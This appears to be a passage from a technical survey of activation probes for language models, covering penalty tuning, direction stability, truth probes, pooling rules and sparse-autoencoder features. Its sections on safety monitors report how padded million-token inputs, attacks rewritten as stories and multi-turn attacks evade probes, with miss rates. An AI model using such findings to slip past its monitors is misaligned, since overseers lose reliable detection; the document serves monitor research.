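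1. Compute the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ of each coordinate j on the training rows only.
2. Standardise all the rows with these numbers: xⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ. If sⱼ is zero, replace it by 1.
3. Fit the probe to the training rows at 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁴/n down to 10⁻²/n. These correspond to C from 0.0001 to 100.
4. Keep the λ with the highest validation accuracy.
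5. Refit on the training and validation rows together, with λ multiplied by the number of training rows and divided by the number in the combined set.
6. Convert the weights back to the original coordinates: ωⱼ = wⱼ/sⱼ, with a new intercept of b − ω·m.

Standardising matters because the penalty depends on the units. A coordinate with a small spread needs a large weight to influence the score, and the penalty increases with the size of the weights. Without step 2, the penalty would therefore favour the coordinates with the largest spread, whether or not they are the most informative. Computing mⱼ and sⱼ from only the training rows avoids a small leak from the test data.

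The search in step 3 starts with the strongest penalty and moves to a weaker one only when accuracy improves, so ties go to the stronger penalty. This is sensible when the validation set is small and many values of λ score the same. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time, but a model with 36 layers still needs 36 × 101 = 3,636 fits per dataset and split.

The rescaling in step 5 keeps C constant. The validation rows make up about a fifth of the combined set, so λ falls by about 20%. Adding rows increases the summed loss but not the strength of the penalty, so the data have more influence on the fit.

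Step 6 can change the probe's direction a great deal. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and the probe gives both a weight of 1 after standardising. In the original coordinates the weights are 0.1 and 2, so the direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations requires the converted weights, because the activations are in the original coordinates.

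The validation data should be split in the same way as the test data, with groups kept whole if the test is grouped. If rows about the same city are in both the training and validation sets, the search may select a weak penalty that lets the probe memorise cities.

### What λ does to the direction

It is natural to think of λ as a limit on the length of w, but it also changes where w points. At the minimum of the penalised loss,

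λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and y is 1 or 0. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and every pᵢ approaches the share of positive rows, q. The right-hand side then becomes q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀). With a very strong penalty, logistic regression therefore gives the difference of means, at least in the standardised coordinates. With a very weak one, on separable data, it approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Choosing λ amounts to choosing a point on the path between these two directions.

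Gao and colleagues analyse this choice with an idealised model. The activations are Gaussian noise, and a fixed true direction v determines how likely each label is. The numbers of rows and dimensions both grow without limit while their ratio n/d stays the same. They split the trained weight vector into two parts,

w = αv + u,

where u is at right angles to v and has length σ. The first part is the signal, since it makes the probe's score follow the true one. The second part comes from accidents of the training sample and adds noise to the score of every new row. For a given amount of randomness in the labels, test accuracy depends only on α/σ.

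For example, suppose labels follow the sign of the true score exactly. If α = σ, the angle between w and v is 45 degrees and the probe classifies 75% of new rows correctly. If α = 3σ, the angle is about 18 degrees and the probe gets 90% right.

The same two numbers determine how far two probes agree. If two probes come from separate samples, their noise parts are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space, and the cosine between their weight vectors is about

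α²/(α² + σ²).

This is 0.5 for α = σ and 0.9 for α = 3σ. In this idealised setting, anything that raises α relative to σ improves both accuracy and stability. More rows per dimension raise it by making the probe less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. The effect of λ is less simple, because too strong a penalty can lower accuracy.

To check the role of n/d on real activations, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data for each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The median rank correlation between the measured accuracies and a formula based on the theory was 0.86. However, they report the best correlation over all the values of λ they tried, and each correlation covers only six sizes. The dimension d was also constant within each combination, so n/d changed only because n changed. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy rises with n roughly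 as the theory predicts, but it can't separate the effect of n/d from that of n alone.

### Accuracy on the row-split benchmark

For each estimator and split, Gao and colleagues selected the layer with the highest validation accuracy and scored that layer's probe on the test rows. The table shows the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models and five splits.

| Dataset | Tuned ridge | xRFM | GCS | Fixed penalty | Mean difference |
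|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSA | 94.2 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| Cities | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Common | 73.4 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| CounterFact | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| HateXplain | 76.1 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Sarcasm | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| All six | 86.64 | 86.37 | 84.89 | 83.56 | 82.68 |

Tuning λ improved scores by 3.08 points on average. Almost all of the gain came from the three hardest datasets, where it ranged from about 4 to just over 6 points. Tuning did not help on Cities, because every estimator was already close to 99%.

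The penalty can also reverse a comparison between estimators. On Common, the mean difference beat logistic regression with the default penalty by 2.8 points, and for all six models, but it lost to tuned logistic regression by 3.5 points. An experimenter who ran only the default version would have concluded that the simpler estimator suits this dataset better.

Switching from a linear probe to a nonlinear one mattered much less than tuning. Tuned ridge was 0.28 points ahead of xRFM on average, but xRFM scored higher in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Ridge's lead came entirely from CounterFact, and xRFM was ahead by about 0.05 points over the other five datasets. Ridge's lead on CounterFact disappeared when Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split.

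The set-up favours tuned ridge over xRFM and GCS in one respect. The final fit of the two logistic probes and the mean difference used both the training and validation rows, while xRFM and GCS kept their original procedures, which have no such step. The extra rows could explain a gap as small as 0.28 points, but they are less likely to explain all of tuned ridge's 1.75-point lead over GCS, which scored lower than tuned ridge in 33 of the 36 combinations.

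### Stability of the directions

To measure directional stability, Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the training and validation rows, recomputed the direction from the rest, and repeated this 20 times. For tuned ridge, they searched for λ again in each repetition. Stability is the average absolute cosine over the 190 pairs of directions, so 1 means that all 20 lie along the same line. Two random directions in a few thousand dimensions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.01 to 0.02.

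They did this at every layer of three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-7B, on all six datasets. The last column of the next table gives the median of the layer averages for these 18 model-dataset pairs. The accuracy columns cover all 36 pairs.

| Estimator | Accuracy at the best layer (%) | Accuracy averaged over layers (%) | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ridge | 86.64 | 81.85 | 0.90 |
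| xRFM | 86.37 | 81.88 | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.89 | 78.49 | 0.95 |
| Fixed penalty | 83.56 | 78.33 | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.68 | 74.70 | 0.99 |

The mean difference has the most stable direction of the five estimators and the lowest accuracy. It averages over many rows, so dropping a fifth of them barely changes it, but it ignores how the activations spread around each mean. xRFM is almost as accurate as tuned ridge, but its directions vary the most.

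The two logistic probes don't fit this pattern. Tuned ridge was more accurate than the fixed penalty, and its direction was more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations. This agrees with the theory, in which reducing the noise part of the weights improves both accuracy and stability. The trade-off seems to appear only once λ is reasonable. An experimenter can then get a more stable direction by averaging more heavily, as GCS and the mean difference do, but will probably lose some accuracy.

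These figures need some caution because Gao and colleagues measured xRFM's directions in standardised coordinates and the others in the original ones. Step 6 above shows how much that conversion can change a direction. They also could not confirm that every estimator lost the same rows. Two repetitions share about 80% of their rows, and hence much of their noise, so probes trained on separate samples would agree less than those in the table.

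Stability under dropped rows is also weak evidence of stability under other changes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed mean-difference vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered Llama-2-7B-Chat about equally well. A cosine of 0.99 between repetitions on one dataset therefore doesn't mean that the concept has a single direction.

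The more stable direction is also not always better for steering. Gao and colleagues steered a model's answers to neutral film-review prompts and had a language model rate the results from 1 to 10, with the steering method hidden. Sentiment in the intended direction scored 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with tuned ridge, although GCS is more stable than tuned ridge. The effects are small, and the ratings cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every output was valid.

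### A truth probe in two dimensions

A small invented dataset illustrates numerically the interference that Marks and Tegmark describe, which turns logistic regression away from the truth direction. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. An unrelated feature, such as formality, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and a smaller source of variation adds either 0.5 or −0.5 to the second coordinate. Each combination occurs once, giving eight rows.

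| Label | Activation | Mean difference: 2h₁ | Widest gap: h₁ − h₂ | Corrected: 8.5h₁ − 8h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 2.5) | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| true | (3, 1.5) | 6 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| true | (−1, −1.5) | −2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| true | (−1, −2.5) | −2 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| false | (1, 2.5) | 2 | −1.5 | −11.5 |
| false | (1, 1.5) | 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| false | (−3, −1.5) | −6 | −1.5 | −13.5 |
| false | (−3, −2.5) | −6 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

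The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference, (2, 0), points exactly along the truth direction. A classifier that uses this direction with a threshold of zero gets only half of the rows right, because formality moves the first coordinate more than truth does.

Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the truth direction, (1, 0). Formality changes both coordinates equally, so it cancels out of h₁ − h₂, and the probe gets every row right. A very strong penalty would bring logistic regression back to (1, 0), so in this example whether the probe points along truth or classifies well depends only on λ.

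Marks and Tegmark's correction starts from the difference of means and adjusts it for the spread within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the rows after subtracting each class's own mean. In this dataset the variances are 4 and 4.25 and the covariance is 4. The determinant is 4 × 4.25 − 4² = 1, so

Σ⁻¹ = [4.25, −4; −4, 4], and Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (8.5, −8).

This direction is about 43 degrees from the truth direction and almost the same as the direction with the widest gap. It classifies all eight rows correctly. Marks and Tegmark call the versions with and without the correction mass-mean probes. The corrected version is linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that it matches the direction logistic regression finds if both classes have the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

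The correction produced the large gain in AUROC that Sadeghi and Becker reported. But it relies on Σ, which describes one dataset. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight ways of finding truth directions and found that the corrected probe did worse than the plain one on other datasets.

The correction also requires choosing a penalty. When there are more dimensions than rows, some directions show no variation within the classes, so Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal, and the experimenter must choose that constant.

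The difference between the two directions also matters for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false row (1, 2.5) gives (3, 2.5), which is one of the true rows. Adding (1, −1), the direction that classifies perfectly, would also turn falsehood into truth, but it would reduce formality by half, since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1).

Marks and Tegmark tested this on real models by training probes on statements about cities and then shifting the activations of statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as false ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for true into false. Logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements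 about equally well.

The gap nearly vanished in LLaMA-2-70B, with 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression. The size of the shift may also explain part of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements changes the probe's score to that of the average for true statements. The mean-difference shift is therefore as long as the distance between the two averages, while the shift for any other linear probe is shorter, such as 1.4 instead of 2 in the example above.

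A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. In the smaller model, the mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely final words scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though none of the texts were factual statements.

### The same accuracy with different features

Tiwari and colleagues had to choose λ when they studied which features of Gemma-2-9B a truth probe relies on. They trained logistic regression without a penalty and with C = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. For each probe, they listed the 30 features with the largest weights out of 16,384.

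The lists changed a great deal. Of the 30 features on the unpenalised probe's list, 23 were also on the penalised probe's list at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and 4 at C = 0.01. The corresponding Jaccard indices (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) were 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07.

The accuracy figures are for training data, where the separability results would lead us to expect high scores at almost any λ. One of the four probes might have been more accurate than the others on held-out statements. Overlap between short lists can also understate how similar two directions are, because similar directions can rank many nearly equal features in a different order. Still, the result shows that a good fit does not determine which features are most important in the probe.

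Tiwari and colleagues therefore left logistic regression out of their main analysis. They used a direction obtained by regressing the activations on two labels: whether a statement is true, and whether it contains a negation. This direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The list of features is reproducible because the method has no penalty to set, but a different estimator without a penalty, such as the mean difference, could still produce a different list. Someone who wants to interpret the weights of a logistic probe could instead repeat the ranking at several values of λ that perform about equally well on validation data, and rely only on the features that stay near the top.

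## Probes for long inputs and few positive examples

Most of the probes described so far read one activation from each text, usually the last token's. But a 1,000-token text has 1,000 activations at each layer, and only a few of them may contain evidence for the label. For example, a user might paste a long program into a chatbot with one request for help with a cyberattack in the middle. A probe for such texts needs a pooling rule, which combines the tokens' activations or scores into one score for the text.

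### Six pooling rules

Let h₁ to h_T be the activations of a text's T tokens, and let sⱼ = w·hⱼ be the score of token j. These are the common rules:

- Last-token pooling: s_T
- Mean pooling: (1/T) Σⱼ sⱼ
- Maximum pooling: maxⱼ sⱼ
- Rolling-mean maximum: the highest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₘ₋₁)/m over all windows of m consecutive tokens
- Softmax-weighted pooling: Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ)
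- Attention pooling: Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores, which also makes it possible to display each token's contribution.

In softmax-weighted and attention pooling, the weights aⱼ add up to 1. Softmax-weighted pooling approaches the maximum as the temperature φ nears 0 and the mean as φ becomes very large. Attention pooling trains two vectors instead of one, with q setting each token's weight and v setting its score.

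Suppose five consecutive tokens in the middle of a text each score 6 and all the others score 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that q·h is 8 for those five tokens and 0 for the rest. The table gives the text's score at three lengths.

| Pooling | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
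| Rolling-mean maximum, m = 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | 3.15 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Attention | 5.99 | 5.62 | 0.09 |

At 1,000 tokens, the signal raises the mean by only 0.03. In practice, ordinary tokens don't all score 0. If their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their mean also varies by about 0.03 from text to text, so the signal is hard to distinguish from this variation. The maximum is still 6, while the highest of 1,000 ordinary tokens would score about 3.2 on average.

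Using the maximum token score can cause false alarms on long texts. The highest score among ordinary tokens averages about 1.9 in 20 tokens but 4.9 in a million, so a threshold that works on short texts may flag many harmless long ones. Attention pooling works well at 1,000 tokens but fails at a million, because the tiny weights on ordinary tokens together outweigh those on the five relevant tokens.

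### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared all six rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could contribute to serious harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside collections, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts about mental health. The average text length in these collections ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with about 99 for the training texts.

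Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them, and last-token pooling was consistently poor. Max pooling and rolling-mean max pooling did nearly as well as the best methods on one collection of medical texts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on the whole conversation, but that in the medical texts they may depend on particular words.

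The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six collections, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes texts, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. It also showed some dilution in short texts. A request for help harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on the synthetic texts. They chose attention pooling because it had the highest average AUROC on development rows from four of the outside collections, and then scored the probes on separate test rows. They did not use the other two collections during development.

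This is good evidence that pooling over all tokens works better than reading only the last token on new kinds of text, at least up to several hundred tokens. The order of the top three methods is still uncertain, because softmax-weighted pooling did slightly better than attention on the test rows.

### When the mean and the last token change places

EleutherAI's 2025 study *Attention Probes* found that whether mean or last-token pooling works better depends on the data. The study used two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and two collections of datasets. Mean pooling was more accurate on most datasets in MOSAIC, which covers tasks such as sorting news, bank enquiries and jailbreak prompts. Last-token pooling was usually better on the other collection, Neurons-In-A-Haystack, but the study doesn't explain why the results differed.

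The attention probe in this study can have several heads, each with its own q and v, and it sums their outputs. Each head also learns a position bias β, so token j gets a weight proportional to exp(q·hⱼ + βj). If β is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the last token, so last-token pooling is a special case of this probe.

The attention probe beat mean pooling on most of the MOSAIC datasets with eight heads, but its results were mixed with one. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, even the eight-head probe had no clear advantage over using the last token. A probe family can therefore contain a good solution that training doesn't reliably find.

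EleutherAI trained attention probes with AdamW and the others with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, which complicates the comparison. Mean pooling did worse with AdamW, and the eight-head attention probe then beat it every time. Training every probe with AdamW would therefore have made attention look better than it did against a well-trained mean probe.

EleutherAI trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the other 20%, and chose the weight decay strength by five-fold cross-validation. It doesn't report any grouping. Its ranking of the rules therefore applies to more texts from the same datasets, while the ranking by McKenzie and colleagues applies to texts from new sources. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their rankings don't contradict each other.

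Attention pooling can also perform clearly worse than mean pooling. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents each token in models' answers by its angular distances to 600 reference activations and trains probes on these distances. A single-head attention probe consistently had a much lower AUROC than mean pooling. Giving both classes equal weight and using stronger weight decay narrowed the gap on long answers but did not close it.

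No pooling rule works best on every task, so it makes sense to choose one for each task using validation data, as with the layer and the penalty.

### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on much longer inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made these inputs by padding short requests with public code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

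The hand-designed probes, except the linear ones, first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yⱼ for token j. They then pool these vectors in different ways.

- The attention probe works as described above, with several heads.
- MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results: Σ_h maxⱼ(v_h·yⱼ).
- Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

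They also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design resembles MultiMax with added gates and regularisation.

The table shows error rates in per cent. Rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories. The weighted error covers all nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary requests by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions by 2.

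| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long texts | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0 | 43.97 | 3.94 | 21.93 |
| Rolling attention | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76 | 1.72 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
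| Attention, with long training texts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 | 2.38 |

The long-text results match the invented example. Mean and attention pooling missed most attacks, while the maximum caught nearly all but raised more false alarms. (The paper's text describes the attention probe as triggering too often on long inputs, but its table shows that the probe triggered too rarely.) Rolling attention avoids both problems fairly well. Ordinary tokens outside a window can't dilute that window's score, and averaging within the window makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm.

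Even with the changed pooling rule, rolling attention missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and 26% of the attacks that unfold over several conversation turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training texts in the paper's breakdown were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

In the last row of the table, adding long texts to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to about 1%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Misses on rewritten attacks fell only from 43% to 36%, so adding long texts mostly helped with long attacks.

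The training and test sets share no prompts, and their prompts are of different kinds. Because padding can hide a duplicate, Kramár and colleagues compared the requests inside 2,147 long attacks with the short training requests. They dropped the 1,711 attacks that matched, which left 436. If they had treated each long text as new, they would have tested the probes largely on requests that were also in the training set.

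They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median starting point, which is smaller than the 0.039 gap between the best architecture and the mean-pooled linear probe.

The design therefore supports only a coarse ranking of probes for new kinds of input. In resampling tests, rolling attention beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time, but beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. The lead of the probe trained with long texts is also uncertain, because its 1.34% miss rate on long attacks was probably measured on a different test set. Every other miss rate for long attacks is a multiple of 1/231, as expected with 231 test texts, but 1.34% is not.

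The ranking also depends on the test. On nine open datasets without such a shift, ordinary attention pooling had the highest median AUROC, 0.983. A logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.951, but the linear probe in this study reached only 0.815. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to their training settings, which they had tuned for larger probes. The same settings may have hurt the linear probes in the cyberattack comparison, although dilution would still affect a better-trained mean probe on long texts.

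### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

A probe also performs worse when the training set contains few positives or many wrong labels. One proposed remedy is to train it on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with only a few weights above zero. These weights are the features, and many seem to respond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

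If a few features capture the concept, a probe that uses only those features should overfit less. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

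The baselines were five methods on the ordinary activations: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, regression on principal components, k-nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues chose among ten hyperparameter settings for each. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes. They fitted logistic regression to these features with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero.

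Kantamneni and colleagues simulated choosing a probe for each dataset. They fit every available method, kept the one with the highest validation AUROC, and scored it on the test set. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options.

Choosing probes by test score would have favored SAE probes, because adding options can never lower the highest test score. When probes are chosen by validation score, a new option can lower the test score if it gets the highest validation score by chance. The difference between the two runs therefore estimates how much a user would gain from having SAE probes available.

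| Condition | What varied | How they compared the methods | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training texts | choice by validation score | chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average test score fell slightly |
| Scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training texts | choice by validation score | no average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, with the same share in the test set | choice by validation score | no average gain |
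| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped, with a clean test set | logistic regression against one SAE probe | no average gain |
| Shifted texts | eight datasets with changes such as translation | logistic regression against one SAE probe | often worse |

Kantamneni and colleagues did not use validation scores in the last two conditions because the scores would have been misleading. With label noise, some validation labels were wrong too, and with shifted texts, the validation set did not resemble the test set. They instead chose one method of each kind in advance.

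A feature that fits a concept well can still be too narrow, as the shifted texts show. One feature detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

CoLA, an existing dataset that labels English sentences as grammatical or not, also has label noise. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, about 25% of the labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and scored them against the majority vote. Logistic regression, a 128-feature SAE probe and a single SAE feature were about equally accurate overall.

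On the sentences with disputed labels, however, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. A one-feature classifier has little capacity to reproduce labelling errors, which probably explains its advantage there. Its overall accuracy was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the other sentences.

### How pooling changed the verdict on SAE probes

Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of it to pooling. On last-token activations, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised their win rate to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use attention pooling, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

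The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts this as direct evidence that the baseline matters, but warns against attributing all the conflicting results to pooling, because the studies also differed in their models, features and classifiers.

Except in the eight shifted datasets, the training and test texts in this study come from the same source, so the ranking applies to more data of the same kind. Related texts on both sides of a split could also have helped some methods more than others. K-nearest neighbours, for instance, would benefit directly from near-duplicates. Averaging over 113 datasets partly reduces this problem, since a quirk in one dataset has little effect on the average.

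The main result seems to have held up. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new SAE design on the same 113 datasets and found only a marginal improvement over older designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a benchmark of this kind was the most reliable of the SAE measures he tested. But it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design, so small differences between SAEs' scores on it mean little.

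*SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression on the activations recovered these features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The gap can't come from labeling errors, as it might with real datasets, so it suggests that current SAEs lose or mix up some of the information a supervised probe can use.

### Training with one to ten positives

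The training data for a monitor of rare misbehaviour may contain thousands of normal examples and only a few of the misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra normal examples help when positive examples are scarce. They compared 13 probes: an attention probe, and linear, SAE and cosine-similarity probes with each of four pooling methods (mean, maximum, last-token and softmax). The cosine-similarity probe compares an activation with the average of each class and has no trained weights.

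One task was to use Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect spam in the Enron-Spam email collection. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict information they have learned. The probes got either as many negative examples as positive ones or a large fixed number of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

The next table shows the average change from using the large number of negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives flagged at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

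| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A calculation for the difference-of-means probe suggests why the gain shrinks. If each class has variance σ² along some direction, the estimated difference between the means has variance σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is 0.67σ². With 1,750 negatives it falls to 0.33σ², and adding more hardly reduces it because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the three positives. With 100 of each, the variance is already only 0.02σ², so adding negatives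 can reduce it by much less.

When trained on imbalanced data with 1,750 negatives, the attention probe had a lower AUROC than the other probes, although it often had high recall after balanced training. The cause may be class weighting rather than attention pooling itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe giving the two classes equal total weight for the linear and SAE probes, but not for the attention probe. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, this weighting makes each positive count about 583 times as much as each negative, and without it the negatives dominate the loss.

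Attention probes may also need more data. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of their training set, mean pooling did best on the small sets, and the attention and softmax-weighted probes overtook it only with more data. A linear probe on the mean activation, with balanced class weights, is a reasonable starting point when there are very few examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam emails based on the real positives. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. At ten or twenty times the original number, average performance fell. The cosine-similarity probe got worse by the most, presumably because similar synthetic emails can pull the class average away from real spam. Linear probes improved moderately, but less at the highest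 ratios, while SAE probes kept improving even at those ratios.

Each experiment used five or ten random splits and a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The main experiments had no validation set, since holding out positives would have left even fewer for training, so the hyperparameters were fixed in advance. The five "best" probes were therefore the best by test score. Someone with only three positives could not have identified them, and the averages in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

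The splits also shuffled emails individually, so near-identical messages from one spam campaign could end up in both the training and test sets. If so, the scores overstate how well three examples train a probe to detect spam from new campaigns. The SMS results are a closer test of this, and in them the extra negatives lowered recall.

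## Questions about the same person and how a probe scores by recognising groups

When a dataset contains several questions about the same person, a row split leaves most of the people in the test set in the training set too. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how much this overlap matters for detectors that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. On one set of questions, a small neural network that reads activations had an AUROC of 0.904 with a row split and 0.765 when no person appeared in both sets.

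### Choosing between two similar scientists

The questions come from the ScientistQA dataset. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built it from scientists' Wikipedia profiles in three steps.

1. Remove the names from the profiles, turn each profile into a vector, and keep pairs of scientists whose vectors are very similar.
2. Have a language model, Gemini, write a description that fits both scientists, and add one fact that rules out exactly one of them.
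3. Give the model under test only the two names and the description, and ask which scientist it describes.

For example, the description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein without the detail that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

Hu and colleagues also wrote two check questions for each item, which ask about the deciding fact separately. They call these questions "probes", but they are not probe classifiers. The questions help distinguish not knowing the fact from failing to use it. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

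The "probe-known" subset contains only questions for which the model has learned the relevant facts. Even on these questions, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B often chose the wrong name. In one version, it was wrong on 461 of 1,084 questions.

### Two detectors

For each answer, a detector predicts whether the model chose the right scientist. The neural network detector, or MLP, follows a design from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). It reads the activation at the last token of the answer in a middle layer, and has two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so its MLP has more than a million weights. The probe-known subset for Llama has 1,077 questions, so a training set of 70% contains only about 750 rows.

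Each answer is a scientist's name, so the activation at its last token very probably identifies the person. Llama's 1,077 questions fall into 335 person groups, about three questions per group. If a person has three questions and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in a 70% training set is about 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

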